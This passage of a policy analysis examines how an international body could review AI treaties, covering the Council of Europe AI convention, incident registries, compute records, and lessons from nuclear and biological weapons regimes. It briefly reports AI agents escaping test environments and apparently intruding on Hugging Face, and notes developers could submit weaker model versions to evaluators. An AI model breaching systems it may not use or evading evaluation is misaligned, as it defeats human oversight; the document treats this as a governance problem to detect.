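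Even genuine laws are hard to compare. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that nearly all twenty addressed the same four functions in similar terms, but differed on almost everything else. Of the seventeen that define which models their rules cover, only the European Union and South Korea combine a property of the model with a numerical trigger. The other fifteen rely on a written description or on the kind of content a model produces. A quarter of the instruments apply to a single sector each, such as finance or the courts. An assessor applying an international standard based on training compute would find almost nothing comparable in most of these laws.

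The Anti-Bribery Convention also addresses this through functional equivalence, which lets countries use different legal methods if the results are comparable. Trager and his colleagues propose something similar in the 2023 paper. The organisation would assess whether a government can reliably enforce its rules and probably whether it achieves a defined set of outcomes, like those in the task force's evaluations. Nobody has yet agreed on the outcomes for AI, but evaluators could begin with simple facts about the regulator: how many frontier models it tested last year, how soon companies told it about serious incidents, and whether it has ever made a company delay a release.

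Assessing governments against agreed standards would expose an idle regulator, but not a training run that the government itself wanted to hide. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, accepts that perfect verification is impossible and aims to make cheating detectable and its consequences serious enough that governments prefer to comply. Evaluation by peers can make those consequences more serious, but a body that cannot enter a company has to rely on other sources to detect cheating.

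### The burden on poorer countries

A poor country could lose access to AI chips and services because it lacked a regulator, even if no company there could train a dangerous model. Something similar has already happened with the financial lists. When a bank stops serving an entire country because it is too much trouble, honest businesses are cut off too. The government may also have too few trained officials to satisfy the evaluators quickly.

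In October 2024 the task force changed its criteria so that the least developed countries would normally face active review only if they posed a significant risk, and would have longer to improve first. An AI body should adopt a similar rule from the start. The risk lies mainly where companies train and run frontier models, so a country with no large data centres could meet the standards with a short law and a named official as the contact for incidents.

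Trager and colleagues would also let the organisation monitor companies directly when a government asked it to. The home government would keep the power to punish companies, while the organisation would supply the expertise and spread its cost across several countries. Its monitoring might also be more credible than a national regulator's. They quote Hans Blix, a former head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, who compared his inspectors to a lift company's, because people would trust a sign less if it said the building's owner had checked the lift. The result would be odd, though, if only companies in the countries with the least dangerous AI admitted international monitors.

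### Leverage over the United States and China

The task force has had limited success with its most powerful member, the United States. Its 2016 evaluation rated the country non-compliant on identifying the real owners of companies. The task force did not put the country on its grey list, and no bank was going to stop dealing in dollars because of the rating. At the start of 2021, more than four years later, Congress passed a law to fix the problem. In March 2025 the Treasury exempted American companies from the law's requirement to report their owners.

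An AI body would have the same trouble. The Dutch government is unlikely to stop selling lithography machines to the United States, which supplies some of their components and could retaliate. The threat is weaker against China because the Netherlands already withholds its most advanced machines from it. Offering China certification would not change that. Trager and his colleagues expect certification to be necessary but not sufficient for buying sensitive technology, so China could meet every standard and still get no chips.

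Trager nevertheless thinks that both countries would probably join, especially if their trading partners did. Influence over the standards may be the better inducement for the United States. Wong and Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership*, argue that it should take part in international forums because rules modelled on China's would raise costs for American companies abroad. China is easier to attract in principle. Its foreign ministry responded to Trump's rejection of guardrails by warning that confrontation would disrupt global AI governance (quoted in Lagardien, 2026, *China can reel in the runaway world and rogue behaviour of AI*). But letting foreign experts question Chinese regulators about Chinese models would be a much more serious commitment than voicing support for global governance.

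Other countries could start without either of them. PYMNTS's *Middle Powers Can Lead on AI Safety* (2026) summarises a proposal by Gordon LaForge and Robert Orr for countries such as India, Japan, Brazil and the EU's members to require testing before deployment and independent audits as conditions of access to their combined markets. Like Macron's idea of tying market access to the Paris Call, this might sway a company with many foreign customers, but it would have less effect on models kept for internal research.

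Britain may soon test whether a declaration is feasible. Prime Minister Andy Burnham wants G20 leaders to agree on common AI standards in a "pact" at their Manchester summit in November 2027, according to Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI*, which cites Politico's reporting. One person familiar with the discussions described the approach as almost a coalition of the willing. The G7 had the American president's support when it founded the financial task force, but Burnham cannot count on the same support. Even without the United States, a coalition could at least evaluate its own members and refine its standards.

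## The case for reviews run by governments with a small secretariat

Under the lightest design, governments review the treaty themselves, with support from a small secretariat. Nobody inspects companies, and no team of foreign experts rates countries.

The main argument for this design is that a treaty binds a state because the state consented to it, usually after a vote in parliament. If an agency's staff could tighten the obligations later, they would be rewriting a text that parliament had approved. Judging compliance raises the same difficulty when a treaty uses words such as "adequate" or "appropriate". Whoever decides whether a country's transparency rules are adequate is partly deciding what the treaty means, and many governments would leave that decision to the states that joined it.

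A light body should also attract more members, because a state risks little by joining a treaty whose staff cannot enter its laboratories or publish a bad grade. It should cost less too, because an existing organisation can lend the staff, and nobody has to hire inspectors or build secure facilities for testing models.

### The Council of Europe's AI convention

One AI treaty, the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, already has this design. The Council is a human rights organisation with 46 member states, separate from the European Union. Its Committee of Ministers, which represents the member governments, adopted the convention on 17 May 2024 and opened it for signature that September. It was the first binding international treaty on AI, and its parties must keep the use of AI consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law.

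The convention would do little to control frontier AI. Article 3 (Council of Europe, 2024) applies the rules to public authorities and to companies acting for them. A party must also address the risks from other companies, but it can choose how. It need not apply the treaty to activities that protect its national security. Defence and most research on systems that are not yet available for use are outside the treaty. A company could train a frontier model and test it internally for months before much of the convention applied.

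These gaps resulted largely from the effort to attract a wide membership. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025) reconstructs the negotiations from interviews. Germany, France, Spain and several other EU countries thought wide participation mattered more than an ambitious text with few members. They gave up little, because the EU's AI Act would bind companies in Europe anyway. The Biden administration would accept binding rules on government use of AI but not on private companies. The European Commission wanted the treaty to cover companies unless a party opted out. The United States, supported by Canada, Japan and Britain, insisted that it cover them only if a party opted in, and mostly got its way. Company representatives' attendance at plenary meetings fell considerably after a full draft appeared in July 2023, apparently because they saw little to worry about.

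The effort to attract members had limits. American officials wanted the treaty to cover national security, partly because countries such as China would then have to accept that obligation or stay out. The EU would not agree. A frontier AI treaty could hardly work without China, because its reviews would then leave out one of the two countries that matter most.

### Who acts at each step

The final text, the Council of Europe's *CETS 225* (2024), gives the parties no staff of their own. The Council's existing secretariat assists them under Article 23. The treaty does not list what the staff are forbidden to do, so the last column below shows powers it gives to someone else or to nobody.

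| Step | Who acts | What the secretariat may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Collect data | Each party reports on its own measures | Demand documents or visit a company |
| Assess it | National oversight bodies judge compliance at home, and the conference identifies problems | Rate a party |
| Draft a report | The treaty names nobody | Decide the format of the parties' reports |
| Convene the parties | The Council's Secretary General | Refuse a meeting that a majority of the parties requests |
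| Decide on changes | The conference makes recommendations, the Committee of Ministers approves amendments and every party must accept them | Propose or approve an amendment |
| Guide and check implementation | Each party changes its own law, and its national oversight body checks compliance | Order a party to act or penalise it |

The treaty sets no date for a review. The parties must consult "periodically", and the Secretary General, who heads the Council of Europe's staff, convenes them whenever necessary. The Committee of Ministers or a majority of the parties can also require a meeting. But one sentence in the Council's *Explanatory Report* (2024) would allow a meeting only if the majority or the Committee asked for it. The treaty's own wording should prevail, and it would let the Secretary General call the parties together days after a serious accident. This is the most useful power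 anyone on the staff has, so negotiators of a future AI treaty should state it more clearly.

Article 24 requires each state to submit a self-report within two years of becoming a party, and periodically after that. Article 26 requires each party to have at least one domestic body that oversees compliance independently and impartially, with enough powers, expertise and resources to do so. The explanatory report interprets independence loosely, so an office inside a government department could qualify if it kept enough distance from the executive and the legislature.

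No provision requires the national overseer to send its findings to the conference, which could therefore receive a favorable self-report from a government whose own overseer had found serious failings. Article 24 lets the conference decide the format of the reports, so the conference could require governments to attach their overseers' findings without amending the treaty.

The conference can recommend how parties should interpret or apply the treaty. These recommendations are not binding, but parties should take them into account in good faith. The treaty does not specify how recommendations are adopted, so that will presumably depend on the conference's rules of procedure, which the parties must adopt by consensus within a year of the treaty entering into force. A government that feared criticism could refuse to agree to the rules unless they let it block any recommendation it disliked.

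Changing the text is harder. Any party, the Committee of Ministers or the conference can propose an amendment under Article 28. The conference gives its opinion on proposals from the other two, and the Committee decides whether to approve. An approved amendment takes effect on the thirtieth day after every party has notified its acceptance. A party that does not respond blocks the amendment, whereas under tacit acceptance its silence would count as agreement. According to the explanatory report, the drafters meant this procedure mainly for minor procedural and technical changes and thought states could make major ones through amending protocols. But one slow parliament could hold up even a minor correction, and the treaty has no annex that the parties could revise faster.

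The Committee's role also fits poorly with the argument from consent. Canada, Japan and the United States could become parties but are not members of the Council, so they have no vote on the Committee. A Council member that never ratified the treaty would still help decide which amendments went forward. Non-members that joined the treaty could refuse an amendment after the Committee approved it, but they could not bring one into effect if the Committee opposed it.

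A party can change its approach to private companies much more easily, because it sets out that approach in a declaration it may amend at any time. The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* lists three such declarations so far. Norway will apply the treaty's principles to companies directly, the EU will do so through its AI Act, and Ukraine promises "other appropriate measures". A government could weaken its commitment between two conferences by sending a letter, though it would still have to address the risks somehow.

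### One ratification in two years

The convention had not entered into force by 23 October 2026, when the Dutch Treaty Database listed 21 signatories, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan, but only one ratification. The EU ratified on 15 May at a ministerial session in Chișinău (Council of Europe, 2026). The Council of Europe's *Framework Convention Marks Two Years* (2026) calls the EU the treaty's first party, but the treaty will not bind the EU until it enters into force.

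That requires five ratifications, at least three by member states of the Council of Europe. The EU is not a member state, so its ratification counts towards the five but not the three. No EU country has signed separately, so the three will probably be signatories outside the Union, such as Norway, Switzerland or Britain.

Some websites wrongly state that the treaty is already in force. *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures* (Werner, 2024), in an August 2025 update, gives the date of entry into force as 1 November 2025 and lists Britain, France and Norway among the countries that had ratified. Britain and Norway have only signed, and France is covered by the EU's signature but has not signed separately.

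Even if countries ratified the treaty quickly, the review would not be quick. The treaty enters into force on the first day of the month after a three-month wait, so a fifth ratification on 15 January 2027 would bring it into force on 1 May 2027. The conference would then have until May 2028 to adopt its rules, and the first five parties would have until May 2029 to submit their reports. By then the text would be five years old, and the conference would not yet have been required to compare countries' records.

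Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026) suggests two reasons for the delay. One is routine, since ratification can require a parliamentary vote, consultation between ministries and new laws. The other is that entry into force would start the work of the conference, which could gradually develop common expectations about how governments should regulate AI, although it is not a court and cannot impose sanctions. The article also cites the international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, who calls the convention "expressive hard law". A government can sign it and gain a reputation for supporting AI regulation without immediately having to change its own rules. Under the law of treaties, however, a signatory must not defeat a treaty's object and purpose before ratifying.

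If the second reason is right, even a conference with no power to punish anyone can put governments off. That would weaken the claim that a light body attracts more members, but there is little evidence for that reason. There is no stricter AI treaty to compare the numbers with, and two years is not unusually long for a ratification. So far the convention shows that a light design can attract signatures, including America's under a president who wanted the treaty, but few states have yet agreed to be bound by it.

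### A framework first, protocols later

The convention's preamble describes it as a framework that states may supplement with further instruments. *Beyond a Piecemeal Approach*, by Villalobos and Maas, examines how governments could use that method for a wider AI treaty. It contrasts this with the piecemeal approach, in which states negotiate a separate treaty on one part of a problem, with no mechanism for adding to it later.

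A framework convention binds its parties from the start, but only to vague commitments, such as taking measures or developing a policy. It also sets up the bodies that continue the work, usually a conference of the parties and a secretariat. Protocols then specify what the commitments require. Normally only parties to the convention can join a protocol, and they need not join every one.

A framework convention with separate protocols would give a treaty review more options. Suppose the convention obliged its parties to reduce the risks of frontier AI, and a review found that companies were concealing accidents. The parties could negotiate a protocol requiring each government to collect incident reports and share them within, say, 72 hours. Governments that were ready could join it, and the others would stay under the convention. Unlike an amendment under Article 28, the protocol would not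 have to wait for the slowest party. This flexibility is also a weakness, because a government with a major AI company could remain in the convention for years without joining any protocol that affected the company.

Villalobos and Maas recognise that danger. Many framework conventions have been ineffective, and they expect an AI convention to fail too if it contains only general commitments. They recommend a hybrid convention that would cover a wide range of AI issues but include, from the beginning, specific obligations and ways of implementing them on questions where states already agree.

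Incident reporting is the best candidate for an early obligation as of late 2026. The Call for Control, the Paris Call and the Bridgetown appeal all support sharing information about incidents, and even the United States and China have agreed on a hotline for the most dangerous ones. A small secretariat could run a reporting system, since it would receive and circulate notices without judging who was at fault. Limits on training would have to wait, because governments do not agree on whether there should be any.

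The Council of Europe's AI convention is a poor base for this work. Villalobos and Maas object that it pays less attention to the risks of advanced models, mostly repeats obligations that states already have, and makes exceptions for private companies and national security. A state that is not a Council member and did not help negotiate the text can join only by invitation, which the existing parties must approve unanimously. Villalobos and Maas note that India has refused to join the Council's 2001 convention on cybercrime, partly because it had no role in the negotiations. The AI convention's final clauses also set out how to adopt an amendment but not how to adopt a protocol. A new convention, open to every state from the start, would avoid both the restriction on joining and the gap on protocols.

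### Relying on existing laws and company promises

Some officials want no new central body, however small. The EU's technology commissioner considers the AI Act sufficient. The Act has a clear advantage over any proposed treaty because it is already law and regulators can enforce it against companies that do business in Europe. The EU's declaration under the convention likewise presents the Act as the means of applying the convention to companies. Joining the convention required little new regulation in the EU.

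As with any national enforcement, governments outside the EU have no say in revising the EU AI Act and no right to see what its regulators learn. The Act also gives the EU less control over a model that a company trains and uses only in California. The European Commission itself signed the Call for Control, which asks UN members to explore a new institution. The two positions are compatible only because exploring an institution does not commit anyone to creating one.

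The Trump administration prefers voluntary commitments by companies, such as the accord six American technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026. Such commitments can be fast. The companies gave themselves about three months to appoint auditors, whereas the Council of Europe took almost five years from forming its first AI committee to adopting a text.

But the accord is an arrangement between one government and six companies, and it gives no other country a right to see what the auditors find. If the promises proved too weak, other governments would have no agreed occasion to ask for stronger ones.

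Governments could still examine the accord in a review under a light treaty. If the United States ratified the Council of Europe's convention, it might argue that the companies' promises were among the "other appropriate measures" by which a party may address risks from private actors. Other governments could question that argument at the conference and recommend binding rules, but they could not require them. This is roughly the arrangement the United States would want if it had to accept an international body.

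### Would governments examine themselves?

Critics of the light design doubt that governments will examine their own failures closely. Self-reports can leave out embarrassing details, and delegates who must soon defend their own reports may avoid criticizing others. When governments disagree, the review can end without an agreed final document, as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty's review conferences did in 2015 and 2022.

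The usual reply is that having to explain itself to other governments has some effect on a government, even without penalties. A committee of PACE, the Council of Europe's parliamentary assembly, took this view of the draft convention. It regretted that the text did not cover companies to the same extent as public authorities, but expected reporting, peer pressure and the conference's evolving interpretation of the treaty to bring progress over time. Under the treaty, the conference may also hold public hearings and propose ways of bringing in experts, so a civil society group could contradict a government's account.

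Delegates might not listen to outside groups. Hoxtell recounts that during the negotiations, governments kept civil society groups and companies out of the drafting group and classified its documents. Officials defended this as a way to work faster and speak more frankly, after earlier positions had leaked. They could give the same reasons for closing a review. Some groups still influenced the text, including its requirement for human rights impact assessments, so outside pressure can work even when governments control the process.

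The reply is more convincing for the convention's subject than for frontier AI. If a public authority uses a faulty program to refuse someone a benefit, that person can complain, a journalist can investigate and a rights group can collect similar cases. Other governments can then check the official report against this evidence. With frontier AI, however, hardly anyone outside a company can tell whether it has hidden a dangerous test result, and if the government has helped to hide it, the other parties may never know to ask.

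A small secretariat is therefore best suited to obligations that outsiders can check, such as passing a law, appointing a regulator with a budget or publishing incident reports. It could do more with these obligations if the parties instructed it to publish the name of every government whose report is overdue and to circulate evidence from outside groups alongside the official reports. The staff still could not judge a government, but the other parties would find it harder to avoid judging one.

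## Gathering the data for a review

Reviewers of an AI treaty could start with what governments and companies choose to report, but they would need other sources to check it. Reporting can do some good by itself, as research on the UN's torture convention suggests. But in 1991, nuclear inspectors who had spent years checking Iraq's declarations learnt how much the government had left out.

### Six sources

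An oversight body could draw on six kinds of data.

| Source | What it shows | Who could falsify or withhold it | What the body would have to do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-reports | A government's laws, regulators and enforcement | The government | Issue one form with a yearly deadline and publish the names of late reporters |
| Incident reports | What went wrong, when and how badly | The company, then its government | Define an incident, set a deadline in hours or days, and require a return even when the answer is none |
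| Model evaluations | What a model can do in a test | A developer that submits a weaker version than the one it uses | Fix the tests, the version and how hard testers try to draw out dangerous behaviour |
| Records from computing providers | Who used how many chips, and for how long | The provider, or a customer who splits a job among several providers | Agree on one way to calculate FLOP and compare the records with developers' declarations |
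| Inspections | What is at a site on the day of the visit | A government that refuses entry, or a company that moves the work elsewhere | Settle rights of access in advance and give every team the same checklist |
| Whistleblowers | What an employer has concealed | An employer that threatens legal action, or an employee who invents a story | Run a confidential channel and look for confirmation before using a claim |

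Computing records are more useful when a developer rents its chips, because the records then come from a separate company. Google trains its models in its own data centres, so it would be reporting on itself. Suppose a cloud provider reports that a customer used 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 30 days. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, a plausible rate for training, those chips would perform about 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit in MIRI's first draft treaty. If the customer has declared only one run of 10²² FLOP, the staff can ask what the other 99 per cent was for. The explanation may be innocent, because the provider would charge much the same if the customer had used the chips to run a finished model for its users.

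### What self-reports can do

Each party to the Convention against Torture must report to a committee of ten independent experts within a year of joining and every four years after that. In *Do Self-Reporting Regimes Matter*, Simmons and Creamer (2019) collected data on the reports governments had submitted and found that torture became less widespread as governments went through the process. They argue that reporting works because it gives people in each country information they can use to press for change. They point to local groups that wrote their own reports for the committee, press coverage, and debates in legislatures.

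The result is encouraging, but nobody chose at random which governments would report. *Ratification, Reporting and Rights* (2015), an earlier article by the same two scholars, found that submission depended heavily on what neighbouring countries did, and on a government's commitment to human rights and its institutional capacity. Governments that report on time might therefore have reduced torture anyway. Statistical controls help, but commitment is hard to measure. The experts' questioning may also matter as much as the reports, and the Council of Europe's AI convention has no such committee of experts.

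Governments have a weaker record under the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspectors. In 1986 its parties agreed to exchange annual declarations, which now cover laboratories, biodefence programmes, unusual disease outbreaks, vaccine plants and national laws. *BWC confidence-building measures* (Shearer, Potter and colleagues, 2024) reports that 2021 was the first year in which more than half of the parties submitted one. CBW Events' *Confidence-building and transparency at WG6* (2025) puts the 2024 total at 113 declarations, from about 60 per cent of the parties. The convention's four-person staff, the BWC Implementation Support Unit, reported in a background paper (2025) that 108 of the 189 parties had submitted theirs by 12 September 2025.

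Declarations can increase in number without becoming more informative. Shearer and colleagues interviewed 53 experts, most of whom worked on or with national delegations, and described continuing doubts about whether the declarations are complete and accurate. They also point out that the convention gives nobody the formal task of compiling or summarising the declarations. Each government has to do that for itself, and it is unclear how many do. Outside researchers can do only part of this work, because governments published just 31 of the declarations from 2023. According to CBW Events, most participants in the talks accept that the forms lack the detail needed to judge compliance, but asking for more detail might reduce the number of declarations submitted.

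The forms are also out of date. The parties last changed them in 2011, a year before scientists showed they could program CRISPR to cut DNA at a chosen place. In August 2026, delegates, who work by consensus, were still disputing how to handle proposed updates, according to CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). Their chairman warned that some decisions might have to wait for the 2032 review conference unless delegates found a way for the 2027 conference to carry them out immediately. An AI treaty should put its reporting form in an annex that the parties can revise every year.

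Numerous delegations told Shearer and colleagues that collecting the information for the forms helped them understand their own country's research and find the right contacts in other agencies. A government that had to list every large data centre and frontier developer on its territory might benefit in the same way. Negotiators could also copy the forms' cover sheet, on which a government can tick a box for "nothing to declare". Without such a box, the secretariat cannot tell whether a country had no incidents or never looked for any.

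Governments seem more likely to submit a yearly form than a special report for a review conference. Thirteen countries in the Middle East regularly send the annual declaration under the Biological Weapons Convention (BWC), but only two of the region's governments submitted a compliance report to the 2022 conference, according to the BWC Implementation Support Unit. Although this evidence covers only one region and one conference, an AI secretariat would be wise to build its review report from forms that governments already complete each year, and the parties should explicitly instruct it to do so.

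### Iraq's undeclared programme

Even a complete and accurate form covers only what a government decides to declare. Iraq had a safeguards agreement with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), under which inspectors checked its declared nuclear material and facilities. After the 1991 Gulf War, IAEA teams working with a UN special commission discovered an extensive secret weapons programme. The annual inspections had missed almost all of it, according to the Congressional Research Service (2017). Rosenthal, Saum-Manning and colleagues (2010) report in *Review of the Negotiation of the Model Protocol Additional to the Agreement(s)* that Iraq did some of the work at inspected facilities, in buildings next to the ones inspectors visited.

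Rosenthal and colleagues report that experts mainly blamed the safeguards system, although the IAEA could have applied it better. The IAEA later acknowledged that the system had until then focused on what states declared. According to a 1997 article in the IAEA's bulletin, uncovering the rest of Iraq's programme and dismantling it took six years, more than 1,000 inspections at over 200 sites and hundreds of interviews. The inspectors had sweeping powers because the Security Council had imposed them on a defeated country, and no AI body could count on having similar powers.

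The agency spent more than five years working out what to change. It could make some improvements under its existing agreements. Inspectors began taking environmental samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared nuclear work, and analysts collected far more information from other sources, according to a 1997 statement published by the Acronym Institute. The Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences* explains that the agency also stopped judging each facility separately and began evaluating everything it knew about a country together.

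Other changes needed new legal authority. In May 1997 the agency's Board of Governors approved the Model Additional Protocol, a template for a second agreement between the agency and a state. A state that accepts such an agreement must report more about its nuclear activities and let inspectors into more places. The Australian foreign ministry's paper *IAEA Safeguards Additional Protocol* argues that without this agreement the agency has only a limited ability to detect undeclared nuclear work.

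Acceptance is voluntary, however. By 30 June 2025, 28 years after the Board's decision, 144 of the 191 states with safeguards agreements had a protocol in force, according to the IAEA. The agency also needs time to reach a conclusion once it has access. It reported that in 2024 it applied safeguards in 137 states with both a comprehensive agreement and a protocol, and concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them. For another 61, it could conclude this only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether they had anything undeclared.

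An AI treaty would repeat the original mistake of nuclear safeguards if its inspectors could visit only the data centres that governments had registered. Negotiators should put the right to visit unregistered sites into the first text, not into an optional protocol. AI inspectors would also have a harder job than nuclear inspectors, because uranium enrichment can leave particles that a swab will pick up years later, while a training run leaves little evidence outside the building except records of electricity use, and its operators can delete the files.

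### The scientists' letter and an incident registry

On 13 October 2026, about 400 scientists from 34 countries, including the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for an international body to oversee AI models capable of cyberattacks. The body would set standards for containing such models and keep a registry of significant security incidents, which the scientists want to make public eventually, according to CNA's *Scientists call for international body to oversee advanced AI*. In the meantime, they want developers to start by keeping these models disconnected from outside networks. They consider companies' voluntary commitments insufficient.

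Nothing like the registry exists. As Accascina observed in July, the world has no shared infrastructure for reporting AI incidents across borders. Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, has suggested an international "technology stability board" whose work would include incident reporting, according to BetaKit's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*.

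Accounts of the letter differ on what companies would have to report. CNA refers to significant incidents, and BetaKit to every security incident involving a containment failure. The narrower rule would let companies decide what is significant, while the broader one may bring in more trivial cases than the staff can handle. A two-stage rule would avoid most of both problems. Companies would send a one-page notice of every containment failure, and a full account when the model reached someone else's system or the staff asked for more.

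Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, did not sign. He has argued that the recent incidents were mainly engineering failures, not signs of existential risk. The signatories agree with him about some of the causes. *Over 400 Scientists Call For International Oversight Of Cyber-Capable AI* quotes them describing some incidents as "an irresponsible lapse in standard cybersecurity practices". If LeCun is right, the case for a registry gets stronger, because other companies can copy an engineering fix as soon as they hear about the fault.

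UA.News' *350 scientists call for international AI safety body* reported that Toby Walsh, an Australian computer scientist who signed the letter, compared the idea to independent air accident investigation. Air accident investigators examine the wreckage and flight recorders themselves, but a registry would contain only the company's version of events unless its staff could demand logs and interview engineers. Each government would also have to pass a law requiring companies to report and cooperate.

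That law would need a careful definition. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) describes a national system in which a developer would notify a government agency within 24 hours. The agency could coordinate emergency containment and then obtain enough access to investigate the cause. But the proposal is for deployed models, and the intrusions of summer 2026 happened during testing. California's 2025 law on frontier AI counts losing control of a model as a critical safety incident only if someone is killed or injured, so an agent that broke into another company and stole data might not qualify on that ground.

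A treaty could instead define a containment incident as any event in which a model acted on a system its developer had no permission to use. This definition would cover tests as well as released products, and an investigator could usually confirm such an event from access logs. It would not cover some other dangers, such as a model helping a customer plan a biological attack, so the form would need more categories.

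### Counting incidents correctly

As more governments start reporting incidents, the total will rise even if AI becomes no more dangerous. Suppose 10 countries report 40 incidents in the first year of a treaty, and 30 countries report 120 three years later. The number of incidents reported has tripled, but so has the number of countries reporting, and the average is still 4 per country.

A steady average can also hide a rise in incidents among the countries that reported all along. Suppose 10 countries report 40 incidents one year, and the next year those 10 and 20 newcomers report 120. The average is four per country in both years. The original 10 might still have 40 incidents, but they might instead have 60, a 50% rise offset in the average by the newcomers' three each. The secretariat should therefore publish a separate count for countries that reported in both years.

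Even that count could mislead, because companies might have become better at noticing incidents or might be running ten times as many agents as before. The second problem is easier to fix if developers also report on the form how many models they tested and roughly how long their agents ran, so that the staff can calculate a rate. Country averages would still be crude, because the United States and China have most of the frontier developers and dozens of countries have none.

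### What outsiders can already check

Outsiders can check some facts about AI without relying on a company's honesty. Anyone with access to a released model can test it, and researchers who download an open-weight model (one whose trained parameters the developer has published) can rerun one another's tests on the same version.

Unreleased models are much harder to check than released ones. The British and American AI testing institutes rely on voluntary agreements with companies, and a government can interfere with those agreements. CNA reported that the Trump administration had been blocking American laboratories from giving the British institute early access, and lifted the block on 11 October 2026. The American government could block an international body's access more easily. Accascina suggests that the UN begin with a small evaluation unit, built from assets it already has, and invite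 the companies to extend their British and American agreements to it. The unit would be cheap and quick to set up, but it would need the companies' continuing consent and probably the White House's too.

Outsiders can find the largest data centres. Satellite images show the buildings, cooling equipment and substations, and planning documents often state how much power a site will use. Analysts can estimate from these sources how many chips a site could hold, but not what the chips are doing. The method works poorly for smaller sites. The 1,000 chips in the earlier example would draw about 1.5 megawatts, which is less than many ordinary data centres use. A government could therefore hide a run just above MIRI's limit in a building unlikely to attract attention. Hiding the far larger clusters used for today's frontier models would be much harder.

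Victims are another independent source. Hugging Face disclosed on 16 July 2026 that someone had attacked it, four days before OpenAI found that its own agents were probably responsible. A treaty registry should therefore accept reports from affected organisations and match them with developers' reports. Victims' reports would cover only incidents that reached someone outside the developer. If a model escaped its test environment but stayed within the developer's own network, only the developer would know.

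Reviewers must still rely largely on developers for information about internal models, as the UN's scientific panel does. On 30 July, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and others asked the US government for clear rules requiring transparency about frontier developers' internal capabilities, testing and incidents. Such rules alone would not give other governments a right to that information.

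### Protecting secrets and sources

Companies will disclose more if they trust the body to keep some of the information confidential, and they have some practice at sharing information in confidence. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group whose members are Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, has set up a way for them to share information about threats from frontier AI. But membership is voluntary, so a company can leave, and neither xAI nor any Chinese developer is a member.

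An oversight body could split each incident report into two parts when it arrives. It would publish the date, the developer, the type of incident and the harm done. It would restrict the technical account of how the model got out until the affected companies had fixed the weakness, because that account could help an attacker. Under the Biological Weapons Convention, each government decides whether to publish its declaration, and most do not. An AI treaty should make publication of the basic facts automatic and require any government that wants an exception to justify it to the other parties.

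Whistleblowers need stronger protection, because a detail as small as the date of a meeting can identify them. The staff could use a tip as a reason to request logs or an inspection, and then cite only what they found in the logs or during the inspection. Parties would have to change their laws so that employers' confidentiality agreements could not stop anyone from contacting the body. Even then, an engineer who reveals a secret government project may face prosecution at home, which no international secretariat can prevent.

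## Convening the parties and writing the report

A government may be able to keep an embarrassing fact out of the review's report even when the fact is in the data. Whether it can depends on who sets the agenda, who writes the first draft and what happens when a delegate objects. Treaties on nuclear weapons, chemical weapons, the ozone layer and climate change have very different rules on these points.

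### From the calendar to the final document

Preparing a review often takes more than a year, and the secretariat has the most influence in the early months, when few ministers are paying attention.

A treaty usually fixes the year of the review. The parties choose the dates and adopt an agenda, normally from a staff draft. Delegates argue over a few sensitive items and accept the rest, which leaves much of the staff's wording intact. A decision about scope can settle a lot before anyone discusses substance. In 2027 the UN will review its Global Digital Compact, a 2024 framework for cooperation on digital technology. Schoemaker (2026), in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South*, warns that a procedural decision "that almost nobody is watching" could determine the UN's role in governing technology.

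The staff's best opportunity to influence a review is in writing the background papers. They choose what to count, which years to compare and whether to name governments, and a busy delegate may read little else. Governments know this, and before the 2010 review conference of the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), they told the officials writing background papers to keep them short and factual and to avoid value judgements. Under a similar rule, the staff of an AI treaty could report that nine governments had sent in no incident reports, but could not say that this looked suspicious.

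Delegates then hold preparatory meetings, where they argue over the papers and try out proposals. The staff run the meetings and brief the chair on who objects to what. Experts may also present evidence and take questions in technical sessions. The staff often suggest these experts, which would matter a lot for AI because many delegations would have nobody who could judge a model evaluation.

The staff usually write much of the chair's draft report. Under consensus, the first draft has an advantage because a government need only ask for the removal of a sentence it dislikes but must persuade every other government to add one it wants. Once the negotiation starts, the staff can offer the chair compromise wording but have little control over what happens to it. They then edit, translate and publish whatever the parties adopted. If the parties adopted nothing, the staff can publish findings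 only if they already had permission to issue them separately.

The table compares four review arrangements and the approval procedure of the UN's climate science panel.

| Arrangement | Who drafts the findings | Can one government keep a finding out? |
|---|---|---|
| NPT review conference | The conference president, after consulting governments | Yes, by refusing consensus on the final document |
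| Chemical weapons review conference | Staff and scientific advisers write papers, then governments negotiate a report | Out of the agreed report, but not out of the earlier papers |
| Montreal Protocol assessment panels | Independent experts | No |
| 2023 climate stocktake | Two co-facilitators, before governments negotiate a decision | Out of the decision, but not out of the technical report |
| Climate science panel's summaries | Scientists, whose text governments approve line by line | Out of the summary, but not out of the chapters behind it |

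### Three failures in a row

The NPT has 191 parties and no secretariat of its own, so UN officials service its conferences. Its parties last agreed on a substantive final document in 2010. In 2015 the United States blocked one over a proposed conference on ridding the Middle East of weapons of mass destruction. In 2022 Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear power plant, according to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026).

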